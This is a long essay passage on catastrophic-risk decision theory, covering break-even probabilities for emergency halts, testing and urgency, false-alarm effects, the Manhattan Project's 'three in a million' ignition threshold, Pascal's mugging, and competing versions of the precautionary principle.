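Paying only harmless firms requires finding out which firms were harmless. A halt can make that impossible, because if the process never runs, nobody may ever learn what it would have done. A government could instead pay the halted firm unless a later investigation finds a real danger or finds that the firm withheld evidence. The firm would then have a financial reason to open its records, which would also help the government decide whether to lift the halt.

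## Weighing the cost of acting against the cost of waiting

A government that halts a facility it believes is almost certainly harmless can defend the order only by showing that the halt does less harm than it prevents on average. In this comparison, C is the cost of acting, L is the loss in a catastrophe, e is the share of catastrophes that the action prevents, and p is the probability that the danger is real.

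Doing nothing has an expected loss of pL. Acting has an expected loss of C + p(1 − e)L, because the government pays C whether or not the danger is real, and still suffers the catastrophes that the action fails to prevent. The two are equal when peL = C, which gives the break-even probability:

p* = C / (eL)

In the halt case, C is 10,000 lives, L is 10 million and e is 80%, so p* is 10,000 / 8,000,000, or 0.125%. The experts' estimate of 0.5% is four times as high, so the halt's expected loss of 20,000 lives is well below the 50,000 for letting the process start. With these figures, a halt lowers the expected loss of life if more than one such process in 800 is dangerous, even though critics can rightly say that the process is 99.5% likely to be harmless.

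Much of the cost of a real halt would be financial. At $10 million a life, which is in the range US agencies use, 10,000 lives are valued at $100 billion.

On the view that a government must always minimise expected losses, p* is the probability above which it is both permitted and required to act. A lesser-evil justification requires a wider margin between the harm prevented and the harm done. If the harm prevented must be twice the harm done, the government needs a probability of 0.25% before it may halt the facility. If it must be ten times the harm done, the government needs 1.25%, so 0.5% isn't enough.

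### When the halt costs more or works less often

The break-even probability rises in proportion to the losses the halt causes, so it would be higher if the facility made a medicine and a year's delay led to another 20,000 deaths. It doubles if the halt prevents only half as many catastrophes, as would happen if a rival abroad had an even chance of running the same process while the facility stood idle.

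| | Cost of halting (lives) | Catastrophes prevented | Break-even probability | Halt at 0.5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Original case** | 10,000 | 80% | 0.125% | Yes |
| **Lost medicine** | 30,000 | 80% | 0.375% | Yes |
| **Rival may run the process** | 10,000 | 40% | 0.25% | Yes |
| **Both** | 30,000 | 40% | 0.75% | No |

Neither complication is enough to defeat the halt, but the two together are.

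A common objection to halts is that somebody else will run the process anyway. Its strength depends partly on how likely that is. With no medicine at stake, there would have to be a 75% chance of a rival running the process to raise the break-even probability to 0.5%. If a halt would give the rival a commercial or military lead, that loss belongs in C. The objection is strongest when the rival is more careless than the facility, because a halt could then make a catastrophe more likely. In that case e would be negative, and no probability of danger would justify the halt.

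### Testing first

Suppose that scientists can test the process before the government decides. The test detects 90% of real dangers, but it also gives a positive result for 10% of harmless processes. Among 10,000 facilities like this one, 50 would be dangerous, and the test would sort them as follows:

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Positive result** | 45 | 995 | 1,040 |
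| **Negative result** | 5 | 8,955 | 8,960 |

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance of danger after a positive result:

(0.9 × 0.005) / (0.9 × 0.005 + 0.1 × 0.995) = 0.0045 / 0.104 ≈ 4.3%

After a negative result, the chance is 0.0005 / 0.896, or about 0.056%. The break-even probability of 0.125% lies between this and the chance after a positive result, so the government should halt the process after a positive result and let it start after a negative one. About 22 of every 23 halts would still be false alarms.

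If nothing can go wrong before the test result arrives, testing first has an expected loss of about 15,000 lives, compared with 20,000 for halting at once and 50,000 for doing nothing. The halts themselves account for about 1,000 of the 15,000. Another 9,000 come from dangers that the test detects but the halt fails to stop, and 5,000 from dangers that the test misses.

A test is worth waiting for only if some result would change the decision. A weaker test might detect half of real dangers, with the same 10% false-positive rate. A negative result would then lower the chance of danger only to about 0.28%, which is still above the break-even probability. The government would halt the process whatever the result, so it would gain nothing by waiting. People who call for more research before a decision often don't ask whether the results could change it.

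A precaution can still be justified after a negative result on the better test, because each measure has its own threshold. The size cap loses only 1,000 lives and prevents 72% of the expected deaths, so it is justified if the chance of danger is above about 0.014%. After a negative result, that chance is still 0.056%, four times the threshold. If the government can use both measures, its best policy is to halt the facility after a positive result and cap it after a negative one, which reduces the expected loss to about 12,300 lives.

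### Urgency and reversible measures

Now suppose the facility runs the process while waiting for the test result. Some share of the danger, f, will come before the result, too early for the test to reduce it. The expected loss from testing first becomes about 15,040 + 36,000f, because the expected loss is 50,000 lives if the danger strikes before the result, and testing would have reduced that to 14,000. Halting at once has an expected loss of 20,000, so testing first becomes the worse choice when f exceeds about 14%.

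A threat is urgent when so much of the danger would come before better evidence arrives that acting now has a lower expected loss than waiting. Urgency differs from severity. A process that might kill 10 million people 30 years from now is as grave as one that might kill them next week, but there is time to test it. Urgency also depends on how good the test is. The government should wait for a perfect test unless at least about 25% of the danger would come before the result.

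A threat can be urgent even if the harm is far off, because the remedy may stop working before the harm arrives, as with the 1976 proposal to stockpile flu vaccine. In such cases, f is the share of the danger that the government could prevent now but not later.

Governments often have an option between a full halt and waiting without protection. If the test takes a month, they could pause the process for that month, which would lead to about 830 deaths, a twelfth as many as a year's halt. If the danger is spread evenly over the year, letting the process run during the test would add 3,000 expected deaths. The pause would be expected to save lives overall if more than about 2% of the year's danger fell in that month.

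The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that an irreversible decision has a hidden drawback, because it gives up the chance to use information that arrives later. A measure that a government can undo keeps that chance, so weaker evidence can justify it.

AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research will end the world* recounts a pause of this kind in biology in the 1970s. Biologists had learned to combine DNA from different organisms, and some feared creating a deadly new pathogen. In 1974 a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences, chaired by the biochemist Paul Berg, asked for a moratorium on certain experiments. Biologists observed it even though many disagreed. The following year a conference at Asilomar in California let most of the research resume under strict guidelines, which the authorities gradually relaxed as the experiments proved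 mostly safe. The alarm was probably false, but the pause set research back fairly little. Berg later said that the committee had overestimated the risks, but that it had no data to go on and had been sensible to choose caution.

Some pauses are harder to reverse than they look. Halting production of a medicine for a month can kill patients who depend on it, and a specialised team may break up if its laboratory closes for a year. Officials can also keep renewing a temporary order. A pause with a fixed end date and a test already under way is much easier to defend than one that lasts "until the risk is understood".

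### What false alarms do to later warnings

The calculations so far treat each halt as a separate event, but people may stop cooperating with a government that keeps stopping harmless facilities. Suppose one false alarm makes owners slower to obey the next order, so that the next halt prevents 60% of catastrophes instead of 80%. If the next facility also has a 0.5% chance of killing 10 million people, the lost cooperation adds 10,000 expected deaths, equal to the loss from the first halt itself. Counting both losses doubles the first halt's break-even probability to 0.25%.

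Tornado warnings provide some of the best evidence on whether false alarms make people respond less to later warnings, because there are thousands of them and about three-quarters are false. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), the economists Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared casualties from US tornadoes between 1986 and 2004 with the share of recent warnings in the same area that had been false, allowing for other differences between the tornadoes. They found that where this share was one standard deviation higher, a tornado's expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher and its expected injuries 14% to 32% higher.

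JungKyu Rhys Lim, Brooke Fisher Liu and Michael Egnoto, however, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern United States for *Cry Wolf Effect?* (2019) and found that a county's actual rate of false alarms didn't predict whether residents took shelter. Most residents thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Simmons and Sutter's earlier evidence that false alarms do some harm seems stronger, because they counted deaths and injuries, whereas the survey relied on people's reports of their own behaviour. The size of the effect is less certain, since areas with many false alarms may differ from others in ways the data don't capture.

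We can't infer much from either study about the size of the effect for emergency halts, because a company can't simply ignore a halt the way a family can ignore a tornado siren at its own risk. Fatigue with halts would more likely lead firms to hide their data, or a legislature to take away the power to order halts. Officials can limit the damage by publishing in advance the probability that a halt will prove needless. If they announce that about 22 of 23 will, the needless ones are less likely to look like incompetence.

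### "Three in a million"

The best-known numerical threshold for a global catastrophe comes from the Manhattan Project, the US programme that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested to colleagues at Berkeley that the heat of a bomb might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Each fusion would release energy, which might cause more fusions until the whole atmosphere burned. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards headed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, travelled to Michigan to discuss the danger with his superior, the physicist Arthur Compton.

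In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton about this in a Sunday newspaper supplement. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes her article, in which she reports Compton saying that he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than "approximately three in one million". Buck wrote that the calculated figure was slightly lower, and the work went on.

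As a threshold, three in a million would have been strict if only people alive at the time counted, but lax if future generations counted too. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a three-in-a-million chance of extinction corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths, as AI Impacts calculates. Accepting that risk breaks even if giving up the bomb would also have led to 7,000 deaths. Compton feared that Germany would build one first, which could have killed far more people, so on this count he was demanding more safety than the formula requires. (Germany had surrendered by the time of the first test, in July 1945, so the expected harm from stopping was no longer the same.) But extinction would also have prevented every later generation from existing. With even 10<sup>13</sup> future people, the low end of a range that AI Impacts cites, the expected loss is 30 million lives.

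Other scientists have wanted much lower limits. Before a heavy-ion collider opened at Brookhaven in New York in 2000, physicists at CERN put the risk of global disaster at no more than two in a hundred million and called this safe. The physicist Adrian Kent replied that this bound allowed 120 expected deaths, and that nobody would permit an experiment that was certain to kill 120 people. He proposed a limit of one in a quadrillion a year, even without counting future generations.

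The evidence that Compton set a limit of three in a million is weak. Buck was paraphrasing him 14 years after the test. In Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, the science writer Philip Ball doubts how much of her interview took place, since many of the quotations match Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word. Compton wrote in the memoir that nobody must ever make the bombs unless the physicists reached a firm and reliable conclusion that they could not explode the air or the sea, but he gave no number. AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set the limit, because he lived for three more years and never disputed the article. But people leave many newspaper errors uncorrected, so his silence is weak evidence.

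Hans Bethe, who ran the theoretical division at Los Alamos, rejected the number. He wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In 1991 he told the journalist John Horgan that he had worked on the problem as soon as Teller raised it and found ignition incredibly unlikely, but that Compton never saw his calculations.

Later retellings have made the record less accurate. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives Buck's figure as one in three million, a ninth of the figure she gave. Jason Matheny, while he was director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), said that by one account Enrico Fermi, another of the project's physicists, had put the chance as high as 10%. He also said, in the same telling, which CSET has published, that nobody did the calculations until after the test. Bethe's first-hand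 account contradicts that claim about the timing.

The surviving technical work gives a safety margin rather than a probability. In a 1946 report, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the rate at which burning air would gain energy from fusion with the rate at which it would lose energy as radiation. If the losses are always greater, the fire goes out. They chose pessimistic assumptions, such as that nitrogen nuclei fuse whenever they collide hard enough, and still found that the losses were greater at every temperature. But the ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell to about 1.6 at its lowest. Wiescher reports in *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* that they called this "disquieting".

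The safety factor was lowest, at 1.6, at a temperature of more than 100 billion degrees. Bethe (1946) estimated that a bomb would heat the surrounding air or water to only about one million. He added that hydrogen, carbon and nitrogen react slowly even in the centres of stars, at 20 million degrees. The factor of 1.6 therefore doesn't mean that the world came close to burning, and no one can turn it into odds without knowing how likely the physicists were to have made a mistake.

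The physicists did have one serious gap in their evidence. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so before the test they could not strictly rule out ignition (Wiescher and Langanke 2024, *Manhattan Project astrophysics*). Researchers at Oak Ridge made the measurements in the 1950s and found that fusion was less likely than the 1946 report had assumed. The report had called for more work because its argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

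Bethe's language became firmer over the years. Shortly after the war he told a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely", according to Time. In his 1946 article he called for a fresh calculation before anyone tested an improved bomb. By 1976, when he called ignition impossible, physicists had the Oak Ridge measurements and decades of tests to go on. He was right, but the 1945 decision has to be judged on the evidence available at the time.

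On that evidence, the remaining risk was mostly that the argument contained an error. Suppose a flawed argument would leave a one in a thousand chance of catastrophe. By the formula in *Probing the Improbable*, the physicists could then have met a limit of three in a million only if the chance of a serious flaw was below 0.3%. The chance may have been that low, since several excellent physicists had checked the calculation and it had a large margin at realistic temperatures. But no document from the time shows that anyone worked it out, and it is more believable that they used the condition in Compton's memoir, a firm conclusion that the bomb could not cause the catastrophe.

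### Pascal's mugging

Under the break-even formula, the probability needed to justify a given measure shrinks towards zero as the possible loss grows. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, described the resulting problem in 2007 and called it Pascal's mugging, after Pascal's argument that even a small chance of infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God. The philosopher Nick Bostrom later developed it in a short dialogue. In both versions, a stranger with no weapon and no evidence gets his victim to hand over money by claiming that the stakes are large enough.

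A government could face the same trick. Suppose a stranger writes to say that 10<sup>40</sup> future people will die unless the country shuts down its electricity grid for a year. The shutdown would kill perhaps a million people. If obeying would certainly prevent the disaster, the break-even probability is 10<sup>6</sup> / 10<sup>40</sup>, or 10<sup>−34</sup>. The letter is absurd, but it is hard to see how anyone could be sure that its chance of being true is lower than that. Even if an official could be sure, the stranger could lower the break-even probability further by claiming that more people will die.

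One reply is that the probability we assign to a claim should fall as its stakes grow. The economist Robin Hanson argued that very few people can be in a position to decide the fate of 10<sup>40</sup> others, so the chance that any particular person is in that position must be tiny before we consider any evidence. The stranger therefore can't strengthen the case for acting by writing a larger number in the letter. This is a good reason to dismiss such letters, but if the stakes are large enough, the same reasoning also dismisses good evidence. An astronomer who discovered a real asteroid that would end a vast human future would have to conclude that the observations were probably wrong.

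Another reply is that the opposite story, in which 10<sup>40</sup> people die if the government *does* shut down the grid, is just as likely, so nobody has any reason to think that e is positive. This seems the best answer to a claim with no evidence behind it, but it requires the two stories to balance almost perfectly. If the letter makes its own story more likely by even one part in 10<sup>30</sup>, the formula again supports shutting down the grid.

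Some philosophers instead change the formula by capping how bad any outcome can be, which stops L from growing forever. But close to the cap, a billion more deaths hardly matter. Others ignore very small probabilities, as a de minimis requirement might. The 18th-century naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero. His rule would have dismissed Compton's three in a million without any calculation. It would also allow a country to run a thousand processes, each with a one in 20,000 chance of catastrophe, even though the chance that at least one goes wrong is almost 5%.

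Hayden Wilkinson accepts the result in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022), arguing that a small enough loss of probability is always worth accepting for a large enough gain. Someone who could save a million lives for certain might prefer a 99% chance of saving 10 million, and then a 98% chance of saving 100 million. After about 1,375 such steps, each multiplying the probability by 0.99, the chance of saving anyone is below one in a million. Someone who accepts every step and thinks that "better than" carries over from one step to the next must prefer this gamble to saving a million lives for certain. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that the alternatives are also unattractive. Anyone who rejects the gamble must either turn down an enormous gain at some step to avoid a minute loss of probability, or deny that "better than" carries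 over.

Someone who accepts this doesn't have to obey the letter. A government that cares about 10<sup>40</sup> future people has better ways to protect them than shutting down the grid, such as watching for asteroids. If C includes the chance of doing good in those ways, C becomes enormous as well, and the break-even probability is no longer tiny. But people who make this argument still have to accept that small chances of affecting the far future can outweigh very large and certain harms today.

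None of this weakens the argument for the original halt. A 0.5% chance is one in 200, and people insure their houses against smaller risks. The problem arises at much lower probabilities, and it can affect serious science as well as absurd letters. The illustrative figures in *Probing the Improbable* leave a risk of about one in a million for any experiment whose safety depends on a single untested argument. If the feared outcome is the death of all eight billion people now alive, that is 8,000 expected deaths. The formula would then support any fully effective ban that caused fewer than 8,000 deaths, even if the only reason for concern was that somebody had thought of a way the world might end.

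## Precaution when the probabilities are unknown

The break-even formula needs a probability, and for many of the worst technological dangers nobody has a reliable one. Decision theorists call a situation *risk* when they know the possible outcomes and can attach probabilities to them. They call it *uncertainty* when they know the outcomes but have only vague probabilities or none, and *ignorance* when they can't even list the outcomes. The experts' 0.5% estimate makes the halt case look like risk, but it is closer to uncertainty if they settled on that number by a show of hands.

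Precautionary principles are rules for acting under uncertainty. There are many of them, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* uses the plural. Their supporters often cite asbestos. Regulators did too little before scientists had proved that it caused lung disease, and when the proof came, it was too late to prevent much of the harm.

### The Rio and Wingspread statements

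The most widely cited version of the precautionary principle comes from the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a 1992 United Nations conference. Under it, where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", governments may not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures to protect the environment. In 1998 about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin, and wrote a more demanding version. It states that when an activity threatens human health or the environment, people should take precautions even if scientists haven't fully established how the activity causes harm.

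Rio only bars governments from using a lack of proof as their reason for inaction. A government that leaves a dangerous process alone still complies if it has some other reason, such as cost. Wingspread calls for action, covers threats that are neither serious nor irreversible, and doesn't mention cost. It also puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. In the halt case, officials couldn't refuse a halt under Rio merely because nobody had proved the process dangerous, while Wingspread would require them to take some action and the owners to show that the process was safe.

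Regulators can make firms show that a new technology is safe without requiring certainty, which critics have objected no firm can provide. They can set a lower standard of proof that a careful firm could meet. Placing the burden of proof on firms also removes their incentive to avoid investigating their own products.

Both statements have the same structure. The philosophers Carter and Peterson, in *On the Epistemology of the Precautionary Principle*, set it out as a rule with three parts:

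- The damage condition specifies which harms are bad enough to count.
- The epistemic condition specifies how good the grounds must be for thinking that the activity will cause such a harm.
- The remedy is what the authority should do when both conditions hold.

Versions of the precautionary principle differ in the harm, evidence and response they specify. One version might ban any activity that could possibly do irreversible harm. Another might require a firm to switch to a feasible alternative once there is some scientific evidence of irreversible harm. The epistemic condition is the threshold of evidence for acting, and Rio and Wingspread establish only that this threshold is lower than certainty.

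### Trivial or self-defeating?

Daniel Steel, in *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, calls the standard complaint about these principles the "dilemma objection". Weak versions such as Rio seem trivial, because no reasonable person demands complete certainty before taking precautions, while strong versions seem to forbid the precautions they recommend. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein describes a strong version that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. But regulation creates possible risks too. If the facility in the halt case makes a medicine, a halt endangers patients, so the principle forbids both the process and the halt.

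Steel denies that the weak version is trivial. He reads it as a rule for choosing decision rules, under which governments should not use any that scientific uncertainty can paralyse. A cost-benefit analysis that can't begin without a reliable probability breaks this rule, and many agencies have relied on such analyses. Opponents of regulation have also argued in many historical cases that nobody had conclusively proved the harm.

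Steel thinks these delays happen because an influential party usually gains soon from waiting, while the harm is uncertain or falls on people who are far away or not yet born. He also examined cases that critics had called excessive precaution, and found that authorities had often not regulated at all, or had imposed mild restrictions that were easy to reverse. Steel's argument is a good one for correcting a bias towards delay in ordinary regulation. It is weaker for emergencies, where leaders may instead be biased towards action because voters are more likely to punish them for a disaster than for closing a harmless plant.

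Defenders of strong versions of the precautionary principle usually answer the charge that these are self-defeating by ignoring far-fetched risks. Steel points out that this isn't enough, because a precaution's side effects may not be far-fetched. The harm to patients who lose their medicine is more certain than the catastrophe. Others reply that a duty not to cause harm outweighs a duty to prevent it. That doesn't help either, because a government that orders a halt causes the harm to those patients.

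Steel's answer is proportionality, which he divides into two requirements. *Consistency* means that the version of the precautionary principle used to justify a precaution must not also rule it out. *Efficiency* means choosing the cheapest precaution that passes this test.

In the halt case, a rule against any option that might kill 10,000 people would be inconsistent, because it would forbid both the process and the halt. A rule against options that might kill a million people would forbid only the process. But if a halt might lead a careless rival to run the process instead, the halt might also lead to a million deaths, and this rule would be inconsistent too. Steel's method is then to keep the safety target and raise the standard of evidence only as far as consistency requires. If experiments suggest that the process is dangerous and the danger from the rival is guesswork, a rule that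 requires experimental evidence will support the halt. If the evidence for the two dangers is equally good, no version of the principle can justify the halt.

This does answer the charge of incoherence. But someone still has to choose the safety target, and most of the disagreement will be about that choice. The cap on the facility's size costs a tenth as much as the halt, so it is the efficient choice, but only if the target allows a possible million deaths.

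Sunstein himself accepts a strong precautionary principle if it covers only catastrophes. His "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" applies when regulators face a potentially catastrophic outcome and can't reliably estimate its probability. The philosopher Lauren Hartzell-Nichols proposes a similar limit and defines catastrophes as outcomes in which millions of people could suffer severely. Few precautions could cause harm on that scale, so the principle will rarely rule out the same precautions it requires. Regulators still need a rule for choosing between options when nobody knows the odds.

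### The worst outcome and the greatest regret

Two rules for deciding without probabilities use only the outcomes. *Maximin* picks the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. *Minimax regret* picks the option whose greatest regret is smallest, where regret is how far an outcome falls short of the best the decision-maker could have achieved in the same circumstances.

The table applies both rules to the halt case, with all figures in lives lost:

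| | Harmless | Dangerous, and a halt would work | Dangerous, and a halt would fail | Worst outcome | Greatest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Start at full size** | 0 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 10,000,000 | 9,990,000 |
| **Cap the size** | 1,000 | 1,001,000 | 10,001,000 | 10,001,000 | 991,000 |
| **Halt completely** | 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,010,000 | 10,010,000 | 10,000 |

Three respectable decision rules lead to different choices here. A government that follows maximin starts the process, because the halt can fail, and its worst outcome is the catastrophe plus 10,000 lives lost through the halt itself. A government that follows minimax regret orders the full halt, since the result can never be more than 10,000 lives worse than that of the best available choice. A government that minimises expected deaths, using the experts' estimate of 0.5%, chooses the cap.

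The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson described a case with the same structure in 1997. A lake seems to be dying, and adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary or might fail. The chemical would also harm animals that drink the water. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5, so the worst result is −17 with treatment and −12 without it. Under maximin, the lake should therefore be left alone. The greatest regret is 5 with treatment and 7 without it, so under minimax regret the lake should be treated. Hansson thinks leaving the lake alone is the precautionary choice, because he takes precaution to mean avoiding the worst case.

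That is hard to accept in the halt case. If the government starts the process and 10 million people die, it is no comfort that a failed halt would have meant 10,010,000 deaths. "Better safe than sorry" assumes that one of the options is safe. If the halt were certain to work, maximin would support it, because its worst outcome would be 10,000 deaths. But even a one in a billion chance of failure makes maximin oppose the halt. "Sorry" can also mean either being in the worst possible situation, which maximin protects against, or having made the worst possible mistake, which minimax regret protects against.

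Martin Peterson, Carter's co-author, once formulated a stricter principle that rules out any option with some chance of an outcome worse than a fixed limit. With the limit at 10 million deaths, this principle would do no better in the halt case, because it would rule out all three options.

Minimax regret seems closer to what most people mean by precaution here, and the economists Anthony Chisholm and Harry Clarke defend it partly because it can justify measures that may not work. But like maximin, it ignores probability entirely. If the only options are starting and halting, it requires a halt whenever halting would do less than half as much harm as the catastrophe. A government following this rule would have to accept 4 million certain deaths to guard against a possible 10 million, even if the chance of catastrophe were one in a billion.

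The philosopher Stephen Gardiner avoids results like these by restricting maximin to cases that meet four conditions:

1. The decision-makers can't know the probabilities, or have good reason to distrust them.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes they are considering are realistic.

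Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. The halt case may meet the first condition, but it doesn't meet the second, because the halt doesn't guarantee an acceptable minimum and 10,000 lives is a lot to give up. So Gardiner's principle doesn't apply to it. Steel objects that the conditions make the decision too easy. When a precaution requires little sacrifice and is sure to prevent a disaster, almost every rule supports it, so such cases don't show which rule to follow when precautions require large sacrifices or may not work. *There is no core to precaution* goes further, arguing from the varied practices of navigators that no single rule captures precaution.

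One way to assign probabilities when nobody knows them is to treat all the possibilities as equally likely. The philosopher Greg Bognar argues that this assumption, combined with maximising expected benefit, does everything that Gardiner's principle does. In the halt case, it would give a 50% chance of danger if the possibilities are "dangerous" and "harmless", but 33% if someone divides "harmless" into two kinds. Hansson calls such reasoning the "tuxedo fallacy", because it treats the world like a casino with known odds.

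Experts who distrust a single figure often give a range. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, considers a catastrophe whose probability lies somewhere between 0.001% and 10%. If that were the range in the halt case, the break-even probability of 0.125% would fall inside it, and a cost-benefit analysis would be inconclusive. Economists often use a best guess anyway, but Hopster regards this as false precision and would plan for the top of the realistic range.

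At 10%, the government should order the halt. But this approach differs less from ordinary calculation than it seems to. If there is even a one in 80 chance that the right figure is 10%, the average is above the break-even probability, however low the figure would otherwise be. Very rough probabilities are often good enough to decide. Planning for the top of the range can also go too far, since a 10% chance of danger would justify a halt that caused up to 800,000 deaths. The top of the range therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on which probabilities count as realistic.

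### Which threats are plausible enough

Nearly all defenders of precautionary principles accept a de minimis requirement, a minimum plausibility that a threat must have before the principle applies. Without it, precaution would apply to every activity, including every precaution, because anyone can imagine a chain of events that leads from an ordinary act, such as opening a bakery, to the end of the world. The name comes from a legal maxim that courts don't concern themselves with trifles. The philosopher Henry Shue calls the requirement an "anti-paranoia requirement".

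Some authors set the minimum as a number. In the 1980s the US Food and Drug Administration argued that regulators should ignore many substances that can in principle cause cancer, because they are so unlikely to do so in the amounts people consume. Carter and Peterson mention certain food additives with a lifetime cancer risk of one in 19 billion. A numerical limit makes sense when toxicologists can estimate the risk, but is much less useful when nobody knows the probability, which is when people most want a precautionary principle.

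The bioethicist David Resnik therefore asks whether a threat is *plausible*, meaning that there are scientific arguments for taking it seriously. He would consider whether the hypothesis fits with what scientists already know, whether it explains anything, whether similar things have happened before, and how simple and precise it is. A threat can pass this test and still be almost certain not to happen. Hopster similarly asks whether scientists understand the mechanism, whether independent lines of evidence agree, how strong and well informed the expert consensus is, whether the system is prone to surprises, and whether there are precedents.

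By these tests, the Manhattan Project was right to take the ignition of the atmosphere seriously in 1942. Teller could name the nuclear reaction that would cause it, and nobody had measured its rate. The letter in the Pascal's mugging example fails these tests, however many lives its writer mentions. Hopster's own example of a failure is the fear that 5G networks will badly damage people's health, which seems to have no credible scientific basis.

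Once a threat qualifies for consideration, many defenders of precaution apply inverse linkage, requiring less evidence for a given precaution when the possible harm is worse. Carter and Peterson, in a second paper with the same main title as their first, support this with the example of an experimental nuclear reactor that might melt down, killing ten people in one version and ten billion in the other. It would be very odd to demand equally strong evidence in both cases before intervening.

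Without a minimum, inverse linkage would be open to Pascal's mugging. Hopster solves this by having the authority consider a threat's size only after the threat has met the de minimis requirement. For example, opponents of solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight, would first have to show good scientific grounds for fearing a catastrophe. After that, even limited evidence could be enough to hold the technology back.

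The drawback of this ordering is that a small piece of evidence could lift an enormous threat just over the minimum and take a government from doing nothing to closing an industry. In response to a related criticism, Hopster says that the boundary may be vague but there are clear cases on both sides of it. He gives a better answer when he suggests that the remedy should depend on the kind of uncertainty. If scientists have only preliminary findings, the right precaution may be more research, so a threat that barely qualifies need not trigger a halt.

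Inverse linkage also requires someone to decide how bad a harm is. In 2012 the discovery of a rare spider stopped work on a $15 million highway project in Texas for several weeks, and environmentalists and builders disagreed deeply about how much the spider's extinction would matter. Carter and Peterson think such disagreement leaves the principle without a fair way to set its evidence threshold. Steglich-Petersen, in *The epistemology of the precautionary principle*, replies that every rule that weighs harms has this problem, and that politics exists partly to settle it. Carter and Peterson answer that in their case the dispute affects how to formulate the rule, not just how to apply it. This objection matters little for catastrophic risks, because almost nobody disputes that 10 million deaths would be terrible.

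### Doubts about the estimate

The de minimis requirement is harder to apply when the evidence for a probability is poor. Carter and Peterson imagine an estimate that a substance has a one in a billion chance of giving a person cancer, with only a 1% chance that the estimate is correct. Multiplying the two numbers, the obvious way to combine them, gives one in 100 billion. This method makes the substance appear safer the less anyone trusts the estimate, although a doubtful estimate is intuitively a reason for more precaution.

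Someone could instead multiply 1% by the probability that the substance is *safe*, which gives a chance of safety of just under 1%. Doubt then supports caution, but Carter and Peterson see no principled reason to prefer this calculation. Keeping the two numbers separate doesn't work well either. Suppose regulators ignore a risk only if its estimated probability is below one in a billion and they are at least 95% confident in that estimate. They would then ignore a risk of just under one in a billion when they are 95% confident, but take precautions against a risk of one in a trillion when they are 94.9% confident.

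Steglich-Petersen thinks the burden of proof gives the missing reason. If the firm has to show that its product is safe, the relevant probability is that of safety, and doubt should lower it. He admits that doubt doesn't always increase a risk. Suppose someone in Baltimore reads a forecast of an 80% chance of thunderstorms, then realises that it may have been for Chicago. That person has no reason to think storms *more* likely than before.

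Carter and Peterson were still not persuaded. They argued that many statements of the principle shift the burden of proof, but this doesn't show that they should. A burden of proof also determines only who has to supply the information, not how to combine it. A firm could meet its burden by calculating either the probability of danger or the probability of safety.

Hopster defends multiplication, provided that the outcome stays fixed. He argues that doubt seems to call for more precaution only because people let the outcome vary and imagine something worse. If the best evidence suggests that the North Sea will rise by at most one metre this century, doubts about that evidence are a reason to plan for a larger rise. But if scientists have already allowed for those doubts and concluded that one to two metres is the realistic worst case, weaker support for that worst case is a reason to take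 it less seriously.

None of these answers is quite right, because multiplying leaves out what happens if the estimate is wrong. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* includes it. If *r* is the chance of cancer when the estimate is wrong, the overall risk is:

0.01 × 10<sup>−9</sup> + 0.99 × *r*

If *r* is one in a million, the overall risk is also about one in a million, a thousand times the original estimate. Doubt increases the risk when *r* is higher than the estimate and reduces it when *r* is lower, so each intuition is correct in some cases. Simple multiplication amounts to assuming that *r* is zero, while multiplying by the probability of safety amounts to assuming that it is one, so that a substance with a faulty estimate is sure to cause cancer. With the full formula, the chances of danger and safety always add up to one, so the firm can calculate either.

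So Carter and Peterson's rejoinder to Steglich-Petersen succeeds, but their puzzle has an answer. Hopster's solution works when the doubtful evidence is the only reason to expect the harm, because *r* is then close to zero. Keeping the outcome fixed isn't enough, because a flaw in a report that a machine won't destroy the Earth makes it more likely that the machine will. In practice, nobody can estimate *r* in many cases. The burden of proof does matter then, because it determines whether the firm or the public bears the consequences.

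### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

Particle colliders smash atomic nuclei or smaller particles together at very high energies. Before the collider at Brookhaven opened in 2000, the laboratory's director asked four physicists to assess whether its collisions could create a black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a "strangelet". A strangelet is a hypothetical lump of strange matter that could convert everything it touched into more of itself. The physicists found no credible danger, partly because cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been striking the Moon for billions of years without turning it into strange matter.

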